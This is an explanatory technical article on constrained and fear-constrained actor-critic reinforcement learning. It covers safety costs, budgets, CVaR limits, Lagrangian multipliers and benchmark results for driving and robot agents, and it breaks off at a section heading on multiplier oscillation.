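# Fear-Constrained Actor-Critic Methods: Safety Costs and Fear Penalties in Reinforcement Learning

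## What constrained and fear-constrained actor-critics are

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. An actor-critic is a common type of agent with two parts, usually both neural networks. The actor chooses actions, and the critic estimates how much reward an action will bring in the long run. A constrained actor-critic is trained to earn as much reward as possible while keeping a separate safety cost, such as the number of collisions, within a set limit. In a fear-constrained actor-critic, the limit applies to predicted danger instead of recorded accidents. The name comes from research on self-driving cars, where this prediction is called fear.

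### How an actor-critic learns

At each moment the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state. *Brain-SAD* (Rong, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a control system for self-driving cars, builds the state from the distance, bearing, speed and heading of each neighboring vehicle, together with the car's own speed and heading. The agent then takes an action, such as braking or turning the wheel, receives a number called the reward, and enters a new state. It chooses actions using a rule called the policy, written π. Most policies give probabilities for actions. In a given state, for example, the agent might brake with probability 0.7 and keep going with probability 0.3.

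An action can bring a high reward now and lower rewards later, so agents are usually scored on the discounted return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps from now counts as 10 × 0.9³, or 7.29. Ordinary reinforcement learning seeks the policy with the highest expected return, which is the return averaged over all possible random outcomes.

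The Q-value, Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. If we knew the Q-values, we could easily improve the policy by making high-valued actions more likely. They are unknown at the start, so the critic estimates them.

Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*, demonstrate the procedure on the Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot with six joints whose task is to get as far as possible in a fixed time. For the first 100 steps the agent acts at random. A replay buffer stores a record of each step (the state, the action, the reward and the next state) and keeps the most recent 100,000 records. After the first 100 steps, the agent draws 256 records at random at every step and uses them to adjust both networks. After about 200,000 steps the robot can run.

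The critic learns from each record by comparing its old estimate with a one-step target:

target = r + γ Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward in the record, s′ is the next state, and a′ is the action that the current policy picks there. Suppose the critic's estimate for an action is 50, the recorded reward is 8, and the critic's estimate for the next action is 45. With γ = 0.9, the target is 8 + 0.9 × 45 = 48.5, so training lowers the first estimate slightly. Only the 8 in the target was observed, and the other 40.5 comes from the critic's own estimate. Over many records, the observed rewards gradually correct the critic's estimates.

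The actor's update compares the critic's value for an action with the average value of actions in that state. It makes the action more likely if its value is above the average and less likely if it is below.

Vernade and colleagues point out that one-step updates can diverge when the critic is a neural network, and that the most widely used actor-critic algorithms have no proof that rules this out. A cost critic learns by the same rule, with the cost in place of the reward. Errors matter more in a cost critic because they can leave a hazard undetected, while errors in a reward critic only lose reward.

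### The cost and the budget

The objective described so far does not account for safety. A designer who wants a safe agent has to write safety into the reward, and the agent may still behave unsafely while it learns.

The constrained approach adds a second number at every step, a non-negative cost c that records a safety violation or closeness to one. The simplest choice is 1 for a collision and 0 for anything else. The designer also sets a budget d, the largest amount of cost that a policy may accumulate. Adding the cost and budget makes the problem a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. (A Markov decision process is a formal set-up of states, actions and rewards; "Markov" means that the chances of the next state depend only on the present state and action.) Eitan Altman set out the framework in a 1999 book about a single controller with several objectives. Its publisher, Routledge,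 lists delays, losses and throughput, rather than accidents, as the objectives.

The CMDP objective, as Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, state it for any number of costs, looks like this when there is only one:

maximize over π: E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)], subject to E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d

E stands for the expected value, and the sums run over the time steps t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected discounted reward among those whose expected discounted cost is at most d. Policies over this limit are excluded however much reward they earn, and the objective doesn't favor reducing the cost further below the limit. Because the limit applies to the expected cost, a single run can have a cost far above d even when the policy satisfies the constraint.

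The word "cost" can mislead people who read across fields. In control theory, it usually means the negative of the reward, which the controller is designed to minimize. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) define it the same way for motion planning in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*. In a CMDP, the cost is separate from the reward, and the agent has no reason to lower it further once it is within the budget.

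### A car at a junction

A small example makes the objective concrete. A car reaches a junction and has two possible actions. It can go now, for a reward of 10, with a probability of 0.04 that it collides with another vehicle. Or it can wait for a larger gap, for a reward of 6, with a collision probability of 0.005. The budget is 0.01 collisions per crossing. (The figures are invented for easy arithmetic. Nobody would license a car that crashed once in a hundred crossings.)

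The reward here measures only trip progress. A collision adds 1 to the cost and does not reduce the reward. Each crossing is a single decision with no later steps, so discounting has no effect, and the expected cost of an action is its collision probability.

An agent that maximized reward alone would always go. It would receive a reward of 10 per crossing at an expected cost of 0.04, which is four times the budget. That is an average of 40 collisions per 1,000 crossings, where the budget allows 10. A policy of always waiting has an expected cost of 0.005, or an average of 5 collisions per 1,000 crossings. This policy is within the budget, but it leaves half of the budget unused and receives 4 units less reward per crossing.

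### Why designers keep the cost apart from the reward

The obvious alternative is to subtract a penalty from the reward for every collision and train an ordinary agent. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, raise two objections to it. First, the designer cannot work out before training which penalty will produce the intended level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns to be reckless, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. Second, a fixed penalty does not account for accidents during training, even if it eventually leads to a safe policy.

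The objection about choosing the fine is the more convincing of the two, because a budget does not make training safe either. Ray and colleagues note that the CMDP framework defines which policies are acceptable but not how to stay among them while learning. A budget does change which number a person has to choose. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced a set of test environments for such agents, gives the example of a car that earns money for each trip and is fined for each collision. If the pay per trip is high enough, reckless driving is profitable. With a constraint, the designer picks an acceptable collision rate, and training adjusts the fine until the car meets it. The designer can compare a collision rate with an accident record, which is not possible with a fine of 100 points.

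There is also evidence that people are bad at combining all their goals into a single reward. Knox and colleagues ran a series of sanity checks on the reward functions in 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving. One check calculated how much collision risk an agent maximizing the reward would take to finish a trip, and compared it with the risk people would accept. Most of the reward functions failed this check. In thirteen of the publications, the reward functions also rewarded habits that usually go with good driving, such as keeping to the center of the lane or not changing lanes. But a penalty for lane changes discourages a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian.

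A separate cost solves only part of this problem. The designer no longer has to decide how much progress is worth a collision, but must still choose the cost well, because an agent can stay within its budget while doing harm that the cost leaves out. Ray and colleagues address the criticism that constraints merely move the problem of specifying good behavior elsewhere. Part of their answer is a conjecture that prohibitions carry over between tasks better than goals do. For example, a cost for striking a human applies whichever product an agent is assembling, but a reward for assembling one product is little help with another. The conjecture seems right for rules this general, but less obviously right for a cost built around the traffic at one kind of junction.

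### The name, and what "fear" means

The name "fear-constrained actor-critic" comes from *Fear-Neuro-Inspired Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023), which appeared online in October 2023 and in a journal in January 2024. The paper presents FNI-RL, a system inspired by the amygdala, a part of the brain that triggers defensive responses to threats. FNI-RL learns to drive in simulated traffic by predicting how situations could become dangerous. Four of the five driving tasks in the project's code, which TMIS-Turbo published as *FNI-RL*, are turns or crossings at junctions without traffic lights.

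Descriptions of the work use the language of emotion. The notes to the code describe vehicles that acquire "a sense of fear". NTU's *'Fearful' self-driving cars are safer on the road* (2024), an article from the university where the team worked, describes a model that can "feel" fear, with the quotation marks in the original. The article then explains that the researchers made anticipated bad events and uncertainty part of the model's decision process. This is a calculation, and "fear" is the name for a number that predicts danger. The technical claim does not depend on whether a machine could feel anything, and the research has no bearing on that question.

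A later driving system gives the clearest definition. For Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, fear is a weighted sum of two quantities: the predicted probability of a safety violation, and a measure of how unsure the predicting model is. Their agent maximizes expected return subject to

E[Fₜ] ≤ F₀

where Fₜ is the fear signal at step t and F₀ is the highest average that the designer will tolerate. This has the shape of the CMDP constraint, with a prediction where the recorded cost used to be.

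A predicted collision risk can rise before a crash and give the agent something to learn from at every step, whereas a collision count stays at zero until a crash happens. However, F₀ limits the predicted risk, not the actual accident rate. At the junction, a fear budget of 0.01 would mean one collision in a hundred crossings only if the predictions were accurate and contained no allowance for uncertainty. If the predictions are too low, the agent can stay within its fear budget and still collide more often than the designer intended.

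Before He and colleagues used the word "fear", *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse* (2016) called a learned danger score "intrinsic fear", but it used the score as a penalty on the agent's learning objective and set no budget for it.

### Three things that papers call a safety constraint

The difference between a penalty and a budget is easy to miss because papers on safe reinforcement learning use the word "constraint" loosely. *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* (Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues, 2026) compares three arrangements in a study of heating and cooling, where every room must stay within a comfortable temperature range.

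One method is a fixed penalty, where the designer picks a weight w and trains the agent to maximize the expected sum of reward minus weighted cost, r − w·c. Enough reward can therefore offset any amount of cost.

Another is a limit on average cost, which is the CMDP objective. The usual training method also subtracts a multiple of the cost, but the multiplier λ rises while the agent is over the limit and falls while it is under. The designer therefore sets the limit rather than λ. Individual steps and even whole episodes (complete runs of the task) may still exceed the limit, as long as the average stays within it.

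The strictest constraint requires c(sₜ, aₜ) to stay at or below the limit at every step t. Kushwaha and colleagues give the example of torque in a robot's motors. Exceeding the maximum even once can ruin the hardware, so keeping the average low is not enough. Engineers usually enforce such a limit from outside the policy, with a filter that blocks or corrects an action before the machine carries it out. The filter must predict what the action would lead to, so it is only as reliable as that prediction.

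The labels vary so much that you can only tell which arrangement a paper means from its formula. Rong and colleagues call a budget on accumulated cost a "soft" constraint and a limit at every step a "hard" one. Chen and colleagues use "soft constraint" for a fixed penalty. They also group the multiplier method with the penalties and reserve "constrained" for the limit at every step. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) count seven common formulations in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. These differ in whether the limit covers a whole episode or each step, whether it must hold on average or with certainty, and whether the threshold can change over time, as a speed limit does along a road.

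Both fear-constrained driving systems use budgets. Rong and colleagues describe FNI-RL as maximizing reward under a bound on accumulated fear, and Hu and colleagues state that fear should not act as a rigid constraint at every step. However, Hu and colleagues' system also has a step-by-step safeguard that hands control of the car to an expert, which may be a human driver or a separate program, when the fear signal passes a threshold.

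## Choosing the cost, the measure of risk and the budget

Before setting a budget, the designer has to decide what the cost counts. Training needs a numerical cost at every step, so an instruction such as "don't hit anything" has to be turned into a number. Safety Gymnasium, a widely used collection of simulated robot tasks, shows the usual choices. *SB-TRPO* (2025) lists the violations in a selection of these tasks: touching a hazard, moving one out of place, leaving a safe region and exceeding a speed limit. The scale of the cost differs from task to task, so what a budget of 25 allows depends on the task. If the cost is 1 for each step inside a hazardous area, for example, that budget allows an average of 25 such steps per episode.

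### Binary and graded costs

A binary cost is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, so its sum over an episode is the number of violations. But near misses also get 0, so a robot that passes one centimeter from a pillar has the same cost as one in an empty room. A cost critic can learn which states tend to lead to collisions, but only from episodes in which collisions happened.

*AutoCost* (He, Zhao and Liu, 2023) tested two standard algorithms in Safety Gym, the predecessor of Safety Gymnasium, with costs that stayed at zero until the robot entered a hazard. The algorithms were constrained policy optimization (CPO), which builds the budget into each policy update, and PPO-Lagrangian, which uses a multiplier. With a budget of 0.5, the average cost per episode fell to 0.5, but with a budget of zero, both algorithms still produced violations after training had settled. A negative budget, which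 no policy can meet, made CPO safe but greatly reduced its reward, and it made no difference to PPO-Lagrangian.

They then tried a graded cost:

c = max(previous distance − current distance, 0)

This cost is positive for every step that brings the robot closer to the nearest hazard, and the max keeps it from going negative when the robot retreats. With this cost, CPO quickly stopped committing violations but lost much of its reward, while PPO-Lagrangian came close to zero violations and kept a good reward. Without the max, neither algorithm reached zero violations. A cost should never be negative, because the robot could then use an earlier retreat to offset the cost of an approach.

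Assigning a cost to every approach toward a hazard, even from across the room, is a blunt method. An automated search found a better cost function. It started with 50 random functions, each a small neural network with 41 parameters, and trained agents on every one. It kept the 10% that led to the fewest violations, altered them at random, and repeated the process. The winning function assigns cost mainly in a band around each hazard. Adding it to the original cost eliminated violations for both algorithms with the simplest robot, even on a task and an obstacle type not used in the search. The reward fell somewhat, but much less than with a band set by hand, which also eliminated violations.

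With a graded cost, the budget no longer counts a single kind of event. If the cost is 0.1 per step for following another car too closely and 1 for a collision, ten steps of tailgating use as much of the budget as one collision. The designer can give tailgating and collisions separate budgets, since a CMDP allows any number of costs, or train on the graded cost and evaluate the finished agent by counting collisions.

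Some training methods cannot use a binary cost because they need its gradient, which is zero on either side of the jump from 0 to 1. *Model-Based Actor-Critic with Chance Constraint for Stochastic System*, by Peng, Mu and colleagues, improves the policy by differentiating through a model of a car's motion, so it replaces the jump with a steep S-shaped curve. In the paper's car-following task, where the gap must stay above 2 meters, the cost is 0.5 at 2 meters, about 0.27 at 2.1 meters and below 0.01 at 2.5 meters.

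### Four kinds of limit

C is the cost summed over one episode. There are four common ways to limit C, and they can rank the safety of two policies differently. For example, a steady policy whose cost is 25 in every episode has the same average cost as an erratic policy whose cost is 0 in 90% of episodes and 250 in the other 10%.

| Limit on | Formula | Steady policy | Erratic policy |
|---|---|---|---|
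| Expected cumulative cost | E[C] ≤ d | 25 | 25 |
| Probability of any violation | P(some sₜ is unsafe) ≤ δ | 100% | 10% |
| CVaR at risk level 0.1 | CVaR₀.₁(C) ≤ d | 25 | 250 |
| Every state | c(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ ξ at every t, with probability 1 | fails if ξ = 0 | fails if ξ = 0 |

CVaR stands for conditional value at risk, the mean of the worst outcomes. At risk level α it is

CVaR_α(C) = (1/α) ∫ F⁻¹(u) du, with u running from 1 − α to 1

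where F⁻¹(u) is the cost that a fraction u of episodes do not exceed. With α = 0.1 the formula averages the costliest tenth of episodes, and with α = 1 it gives the ordinary mean. Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026), in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, prove that when costs are non-negative, CVaR can be as high as the mean divided by α. The erratic policy reaches that maximum, 25/0.1 = 250, so a budget on the mean could hardly give less protection against bad episodes.

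CVaR favors the steady policy, and the probability of any violation favors the erratic one. CVaR is the better measure if each unit of cost is a minor scrape, since regular scrapes are better than occasionally destroying the machine. If any violation is a disaster, the probability of violation is better, because the erratic policy ruins ten episodes in a hundred and the steady policy ruins all of them.

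The choice between expected cost and CVaR matters less when the first collision ends the episode. C is then either 0 or 1, so the expected cost equals the probability of a collision. If that probability is at most α, CVaR is the probability divided by α, so a CVaR budget is equivalent to a tighter budget on the expected cost.

Costs can also vary widely between episodes without any rare disaster. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) has a toy problem in which going left brings one unit of reward and one of damage, and going right ends the episode. If total damage must never exceed 5, the best policy goes left exactly five times. If only the expected damage must stay within 5, the best policy goes left with probability 5/6 each time. Both policies average five units of reward and five of damage, but the second exceeds 5 units of damage in about a third of episodes and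 10 units in about 13%.

The fear constraint has the same weakness, because a car could satisfy it with long stretches of low fear and a few seconds of extreme danger.

A limit on the probability of any violation is awkward to train with. A cost critic works by adding up costs over time, but a second violation in the same episode does not change whether the episode was safe. Many methods therefore use a substitute, based on an inequality in the survey by Wachi and colleagues:

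P(any violation) ≤ E[number of violations]

An episode with violations counts once on the left and at least once on the right, so keeping the expected number of violations below δ also keeps the probability of a violation below δ, but the converse does not hold. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023) point out in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* that a budget on expected cost can permit violations in every episode, as it does for the steady policy.

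Limiting the expected number of violations instead of the probability of an unsafe episode can make a policy far too cautious. When Peng and colleagues asked for 90% safe episodes in the car-following task, a method that limited the expected number kept 99.72% of episodes safe and earned a reward of 31.84. Their own method, which stops optimizing for safety once the measured probability is high enough, kept 90.28% safe and earned 50.17. Caution explains only part of this gap in reward. When they asked for 99.9%, the two methods were about equally safe, but their rewards still differed by 14 points. Most of the difference probably came from their method's use of a model of the car's motion.

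In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) avoid the substitute by scoring each complete episode as safe or unsafe and adjusting the probabilities of all its actions by that score. They prove that, with high probability, the constraint violation during training stays within a bound that depends on the estimation error. Policies trained in simulation ran on a humanoid robot and a small drone without further training, although some of the proof's assumptions did not hold in those experiments.

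A later section covers the methods that enforce a limit in every state.

### Actor-critics that limit the worst outcomes

*WCSAC* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2021) introduced Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic, an early actor-critic with a CVaR constraint. It builds on Soft Actor-Critic, which adds a bonus for randomness in the policy so that the agent keeps exploring. An ordinary cost critic estimates only the mean of the future cost. WCSAC adds a second network to estimate the variance and assumes that the cost follows a normal distribution. CVaR is then the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation, 1.755 for α = 0.1 and 0.80 for α = 0.5. WCSAC uses this value instead of the expected cost in both the actor's objective and the rule that adjusts the Lagrange multiplier.

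In the main test, a simulated robot had to reach a goal while avoiding a hazardous area. Each step inside the area cost 1, and the budget was 15 per episode. Yang and colleagues ran the finished policies 300 times:

| Agent | Mean cost | Mean cost of the worst tenth | Mean return |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, no constraint | 21.7 | 56.5 | 0.97 |
| SAC-Lagrangian, budget on the mean | 14.3 | 141.8 | 0.27 |
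| WCSAC, α = 0.9 | 4.2 | 31.4 | 0.56 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.5 | 1.8 | 17.9 | 0.19 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.1 | 1.4 | 14.3 | −0.43 |

SAC-Lagrangian met its budget, but its worst episodes had more than twice the cost of the unconstrained agent's worst episodes. Nearly all of its cost fell in the worst tenth of episodes, as with the erratic policy. WCSAC with α = 0.1 was the only agent to keep cost in the worst tenth below 15, and it had the lowest return of the five. WCSAC with α = 0.9 did better than SAC-Lagrangian on all three measures. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because each agent had only three training runs and the worst tenth is only 30 episodes.

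The design's weak point is its assumption that costs follow a bell curve. The erratic policy has a standard deviation of 75, so the formula gives a CVaR of 25 + 1.755 × 75, or about 157, but the true value is 250.

Safe Langevin Soft Actor-Critic (SL-SAC), by Keswani and colleagues, estimates CVaR without assuming that costs follow a bell curve. Its cost critic takes a fraction, such as 0.95, as an extra input and estimates the cost that this fraction of outcomes do not exceed. Averaging these estimates over the upper tail gives CVaR. WCSAC adjusts the multiplier using the critic's estimate, so a critic that underestimates danger early in training keeps the multiplier too low. SL-SAC instead uses the CVaR of the costs incurred in recent episodes.

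SL-SAC trains its three pairs of reward critics with a Langevin method, which adds random noise to each update to keep the critics from all settling on the same poor solution. The same noise made the cost critic unstable, so that critic learns without it.

On ten Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a budget of 25, SL-SAC's average cost was always within the budget. It had the lowest cost of six algorithms in seven tasks, counting one tie, and the highest return in four. In a task where a four-legged robot must respect a speed limit, its cost was 3.57 and its return 3,104, against 10.60 and 2,846 for a later version of WCSAC. In one of the navigation tasks, WCSAC had a much lower cost, 3.17 against 16.93, but half the return. These are average costs, so they are only indirect evidence about the worst episodes.

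The risk level in these tests was 0.5, which is mild. A policy with a cost of 0 in 95% of episodes and 250 in the rest has a CVaR of exactly 25 at that level and would pass. At level 0.1, its CVaR is 125. Estimates get worse at lower levels, which is one reason to avoid them. By Keswani and colleagues' bound, the error in CVaR can be up to 1/√α times the critic's typical error, or 1.4 times at α = 0.5 and 3.2 times at α = 0.1. Still, when they lowered the level from 1.0 to 0.2 in a separate test, they reduced the cost and maintained the return, so a stricter setting may have been practical.

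Keswani and colleagues also tested SL-SAC in MetaDrive, a driving simulator, with a cost of 1 for a collision or leaving the road and a budget of 0.1. SL-SAC settled at a lower cost than the other algorithms, but no algorithm met the budget. They attribute this to unavoidable randomness in the traffic, which would mean that no policy could have met it.

### What discounting does to a budget

The CMDP objective discounts costs as well as rewards. With γ = 0.99, a collision at step 100 counts as 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. A discounted budget of 0.01 therefore allows 0.01/0.37, or about 0.027, such collisions per episode, nearly three times the 0.01 the designer may have intended. From step 459 onward a collision counts as less than 0.01, so a policy could crash that late in every episode and stay within the budget.

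A designer who starts from a real accident rate has to convert it. The simplest conversion assumes that costs fall evenly over an episode of T steps:

discounted budget = d × (1 − γᵀ) / (T × (1 − γ))

This conversion turns Yang and colleagues' limit of 15 per 1,000-step episode into a budget of about 1.5. That budget is too loose if the hazards come late in the episode.

The cost can also have its own discount factor, closer to 1 than the one for reward. At 0.999, a collision at step 100 counts as 0.90, though the critic then has to predict much further ahead. SL-SAC adjusts its multiplier using each episode's undiscounted total cost, but its cost critic still discounts, so the actor gives late collisions less weight. The inequality between the probability of a violation and the expected number of violations also requires an undiscounted count.

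### Learning the cost from people's judgments

Some requirements are hard to write as a formula. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) gives the examples of aggressive lane changes and risky overtakes. Its method, RLSF, takes the budget as known and learns a binary cost from an evaluator, either a person or a program. The evaluator reviews a recorded episode and marks each segment as unsafe if anything unsafe happened in it. RLSF gives each state the label of its segment and trains a classifier on the labelled states. A state gets a cost of 1 if it appears more often in unsafe segments than in safe ones.

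This procedure overstates danger. A harmless stretch of road that drivers usually pass just before a risky overtake will often share a segment with the overtake, so the classifier may mark the stretch as unsafe. Chirra and colleagues prove that if correct labels cover every state, the classifier can only overstate danger, so a policy that keeps the learned cost within the budget also keeps the true cost within it. Shorter segments reduce the error but need more labels. To limit the labelling work, RLSF sends the evaluator only episodes with enough new states.

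Another approach asks which of two episodes was safer. The standard way to turn such answers into numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, which sets the probability that episode 1 is preferred to episode 2 at

1 / (1 + exp(Ĉ₁ − Ĉ₂))

where Ĉ is the learned cost of an episode. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, argue that this model underestimates the average cost. One collision often leads to more, so true costs have a long upper tail, and comparisons reveal the order of episodes much better than the distances between them. If a model learned a cost of 30 for the erratic policy's bad episodes instead of 250, it would still rank every pair correctly, but the average would drop from 25 to 3.

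Their remedy adds a safe-or-unsafe label for each episode and trains the model to score unsafe episodes above a margin rather than just above zero. On a navigation task with a true budget of 20, the resulting agent had a true cost of 18.5 and a return of 23.4. An agent trained on the true cost had a cost of 20.7 and a return of 23.5. The standard comparison model led to a cost of 27.0, well over budget, and RLSF led to a cost of 8.2 but a return of only 5.8. The margin needs tuning, since raising it from 1 to 2 made the agent too cautious. The method also assumes that evaluators never make mistakes or contradict themselves, which is a strong assumption for people judging traffic.

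### Recognizing a badly chosen cost

The most worrying sign is an agent that meets its budget and still behaves dangerously, as SAC-Lagrangian did in the hazard test. The cost in that test was reasonable, but the bad episodes were lost in the average, and a plot of the cost of each episode would have shown them. If that plot looks fine and the driving still looks alarming, the cost is probably missing a harm. For example, a car whose cost includes only its own collisions may cut in so sharply that others have to brake hard. Recording a few quantities outside the cost, such as the smallest gap or the hardest braking by nearby cars, makes such behavior visible.

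Poor reward with much of the budget unused suggests the opposite mistake, a cost function that penalizes harmless states. In a robot button-pressing task with a budget of 40, Li and colleagues found that the RLSF agent had a true cost of only 4.3 and a negative return.

An agent whose cost never falls to its budget is harder to diagnose. The cost function may give too little warning, as in the zero-budget runs in Safety Gym, or the budget may be impossible to meet, as it perhaps was in MetaDrive. Training a second agent to minimize cost and ignore reward helps to distinguish these cases. If that agent meets the budget, the budget is feasible and the problem is in the cost function or the training.

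None of these checks works if the designer looks only at the training cost. When He, Zhao and Liu used the cost function found by search, the training cost stayed above its budget of zero while actual violations disappeared. Li and colleagues saw the reverse with the standard comparison model, whose agent satisfied the learned constraint but exceeded the true budget by about a third.

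## Training the actor, the critics and the multiplier

Once a designer has chosen a cost and a budget, the usual way to train an agent within that budget is to weight the cost by a multiplier λ that changes during training.

### The Lagrangian

Let J_r(π) be a policy's expected return and J_c(π) its expected cost. The Lagrangian combines the two, using the multiplier λ, which is never negative:

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ (J_c(π) − d)

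L penalizes a policy by λ for each unit of cost over budget and credits it λ for each unit under budget. Because the term λd is the same for every policy, maximizing L for a fixed λ is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward r − λc, as Kushwaha and colleagues show. Any standard algorithm can do this, which leaves the problem of finding the right λ.

Let g(λ) be the highest value of L that any policy reaches at a given λ. A policy within the budget has J_c − d ≤ 0, so its value of L is at least its return. So for every λ, g(λ) is an upper bound on the best return possible within the budget, and the goal is to find the λ that gives the lowest bound.

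In a CMDP with finitely many states and actions, the lowest bound exactly equals the best return, provided some policy can meet the budget. Return and cost are both weighted sums of how often the agent takes each action in each state, so the CMDP can be written as a linear program. The optimum of a linear program equals its best bound. A neural network cannot represent every policy, so for deep actor-critics the two are only approximately equal.

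The slope of g at λ is d − J_c(π), where π is the best policy at that price. Moving λ against the slope gives the update rule:

λ ← max(0, λ + η (J_c(π) − d))

The step size η sets how fast the multiplier λ changes. The max keeps λ from going negative, since a negative value would reward the agent for causing damage.

### Solving the junction

At the junction from the opening section, going earns 10 and has a collision probability of 0.04, waiting earns 6 and has a collision probability of 0.005, and the budget is 0.01. If the car goes with probability p, its expected reward is 6 + 4p and its expected cost is 0.005 + 0.035p. Both rise with p, so the best policy uses the whole budget. Setting 0.005 + 0.035p = 0.01 gives p = 1/7. The car goes one time in seven and earns about 6.57 on average, compared with 6 if it always waits.

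With a multiplier of λ, going is worth 10 − 0.04λ and waiting is worth 6 − 0.005λ. These are equal when λ = 4/0.035, or about 114.3. An agent with λ fixed at 114 always goes and has four times the permitted collisions, while an agent with λ fixed at 115 always waits. When λ is exactly 4/0.035, every mixture of going and waiting scores the same, so no fixed penalty reliably leads the agent to the policy of going one time in seven.

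The multiplier also measures how much raising the budget would increase the best return. Raising the budget by 0.001 would add 0.001 × 114.3, or about 0.11 per crossing. At that rate, each additional collision allows about 114 more units of reward, roughly the total from eleven quick crossings. A designer can use this figure to judge whether the extra reward justifies the extra collisions.

### One training round

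In a real task, nobody knows the risks in advance, so the algorithm estimates them. It begins each round by running the current policy in the environment and recording every step, including its cost.

The algorithm then fits the two critics. The cost critic Q_c minimizes its squared distance from the one-step target:

cost critic loss = (Q_c(s, a) − [c + γ Q_c(s′, a′)])²

After a collision, this loss first raises the estimate for the action just before it. Later updates carry the increase back to earlier steps, because the targets for those steps include the raised estimate.

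A single critic could learn the combined reward r − λc, and some early methods used one, but its estimates would go out of date whenever λ changed. Because λ can change quickly, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, kept separate critics, which need no relearning when λ changes.

Next, the actor shifts toward actions with a high Q_r − λQ_c. A large λ would make these shifts very large, so Stooke and colleagues divide the expression by 1 + λ. With the junction's λ of 114.3, the reward has a weight of about 0.009 and the cost about 0.991.

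Finally, the algorithm compares the cost with the budget and updates λ.

### The soft actor-critic and PPO versions

SAC-Lagrangian applies this procedure to Soft Actor-Critic. Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026), in *SGPC*, give its losses, which training minimizes:

actor loss = E[α log π(a|s) − min(Q_r1(s, a), Q_r2(s, a)) + λ Q_c(s, a)]

multiplier loss = λ E[d − Q_c(s, a)]

The first term of the actor loss is the bonus for randomness, and α sets its strength. The actor tends to find actions whose reward the critics overestimate, so SAC trains two reward critics and uses the lower value. For cost, the dangerous error is underestimation, because it draws the actor to actions that are costlier than the critic predicts. A designer who adds a second cost critic should use the higher value.

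The averages use states from the replay buffer, many of them from the middle of an episode. Q_c counts only future cost, so its average over the buffer can differ from the whole-episode cost that the budget limits.

PPO-Lagrangian avoids this mismatch by comparing the budget with the average cost of the latest episodes. PPO, or proximal policy optimization, collects fresh data with the current policy in every round. Its critics estimate the value of each state, from which it computes advantages: A_r is how much more reward an action brought than the average in that state, and A_c is the same for cost. The loss is

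actor loss = −E[min(ρA, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) A)], with A = (A_r − λA_c)/(1 + λ)

where ρ is the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The clip removes any gain from changing a probability by more than 20% in a round.

In *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) collected 20,000 steps per round and started λ at 0.001 with a step size of 0.035. With their cost budget of 25, a round with an average cost of 45 would raise λ by 0.7 under the update rule. According to *Lagrangian Methods* in the documentation for OmniSafe, a safe reinforcement learning library, a large starting λ or step size can leave the agent with little reward, and small values can leave it over budget.

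SAC-Lagrangian needs less interaction with the environment than PPO-Lagrangian because it reuses old data, but its value estimates are more prone to bias. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) describes PPO-Lagrangian as steadier but in need of more data.

### From early constrained actor-critics to Safety Gym

V. S. Borkar published an actor-critic algorithm for CMDPs in 2005. Spoor and colleagues credit him with proving that the multiplier converges to its optimal value if it changes much more slowly than the actor and critic. Reward Constrained Policy Optimization (RCPO) applied the approach to deep networks in 2018, with one critic for the penalized reward. It also relied on updating the multiplier slowly, and Stooke and colleagues point out that this can lead to many unsafe policies before the penalty takes full effect.

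Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), from 2017, instead uses a bound on how much the returns of two similar policies can differ. If each update is small enough, CPO can use this bound to predict the new policy's cost well, and it picks the best nearby policy that should stay within the budget. The policy therefore nearly satisfies the constraint in every round, but the search for a suitable step size is slow.

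Safety Gym allowed researchers to compare these methods. Its robots range from a simple point to Doggo, a four-legged robot with 12 joints. In a typical task, the robot must reach a goal, and a new one appears each time it succeeds until the episode ends at 1,000 steps. Hazards are placed at random, often on the way to the goal, and add to the safety cost without necessarily slowing the robot. In the 2019 tests by Ray and colleagues, simple Lagrangian methods did as well as CPO or better.

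Later benchmarks broadly agree. *GUARD* (2023) found Lagrangian methods the safest group overall, while methods based on CPO kept more reward but became less safe on complex robots. On robot arms, however, the Lagrangian methods struggled to earn reward. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023) calls the Lagrangian method a dependable baseline with limitations. For example, on an ant robot whose legs several agents control jointly, the Lagrangian version cut the cost from 894 to zero, but the reward fell from 4,260 to 2,423.

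### Why the multiplier oscillates

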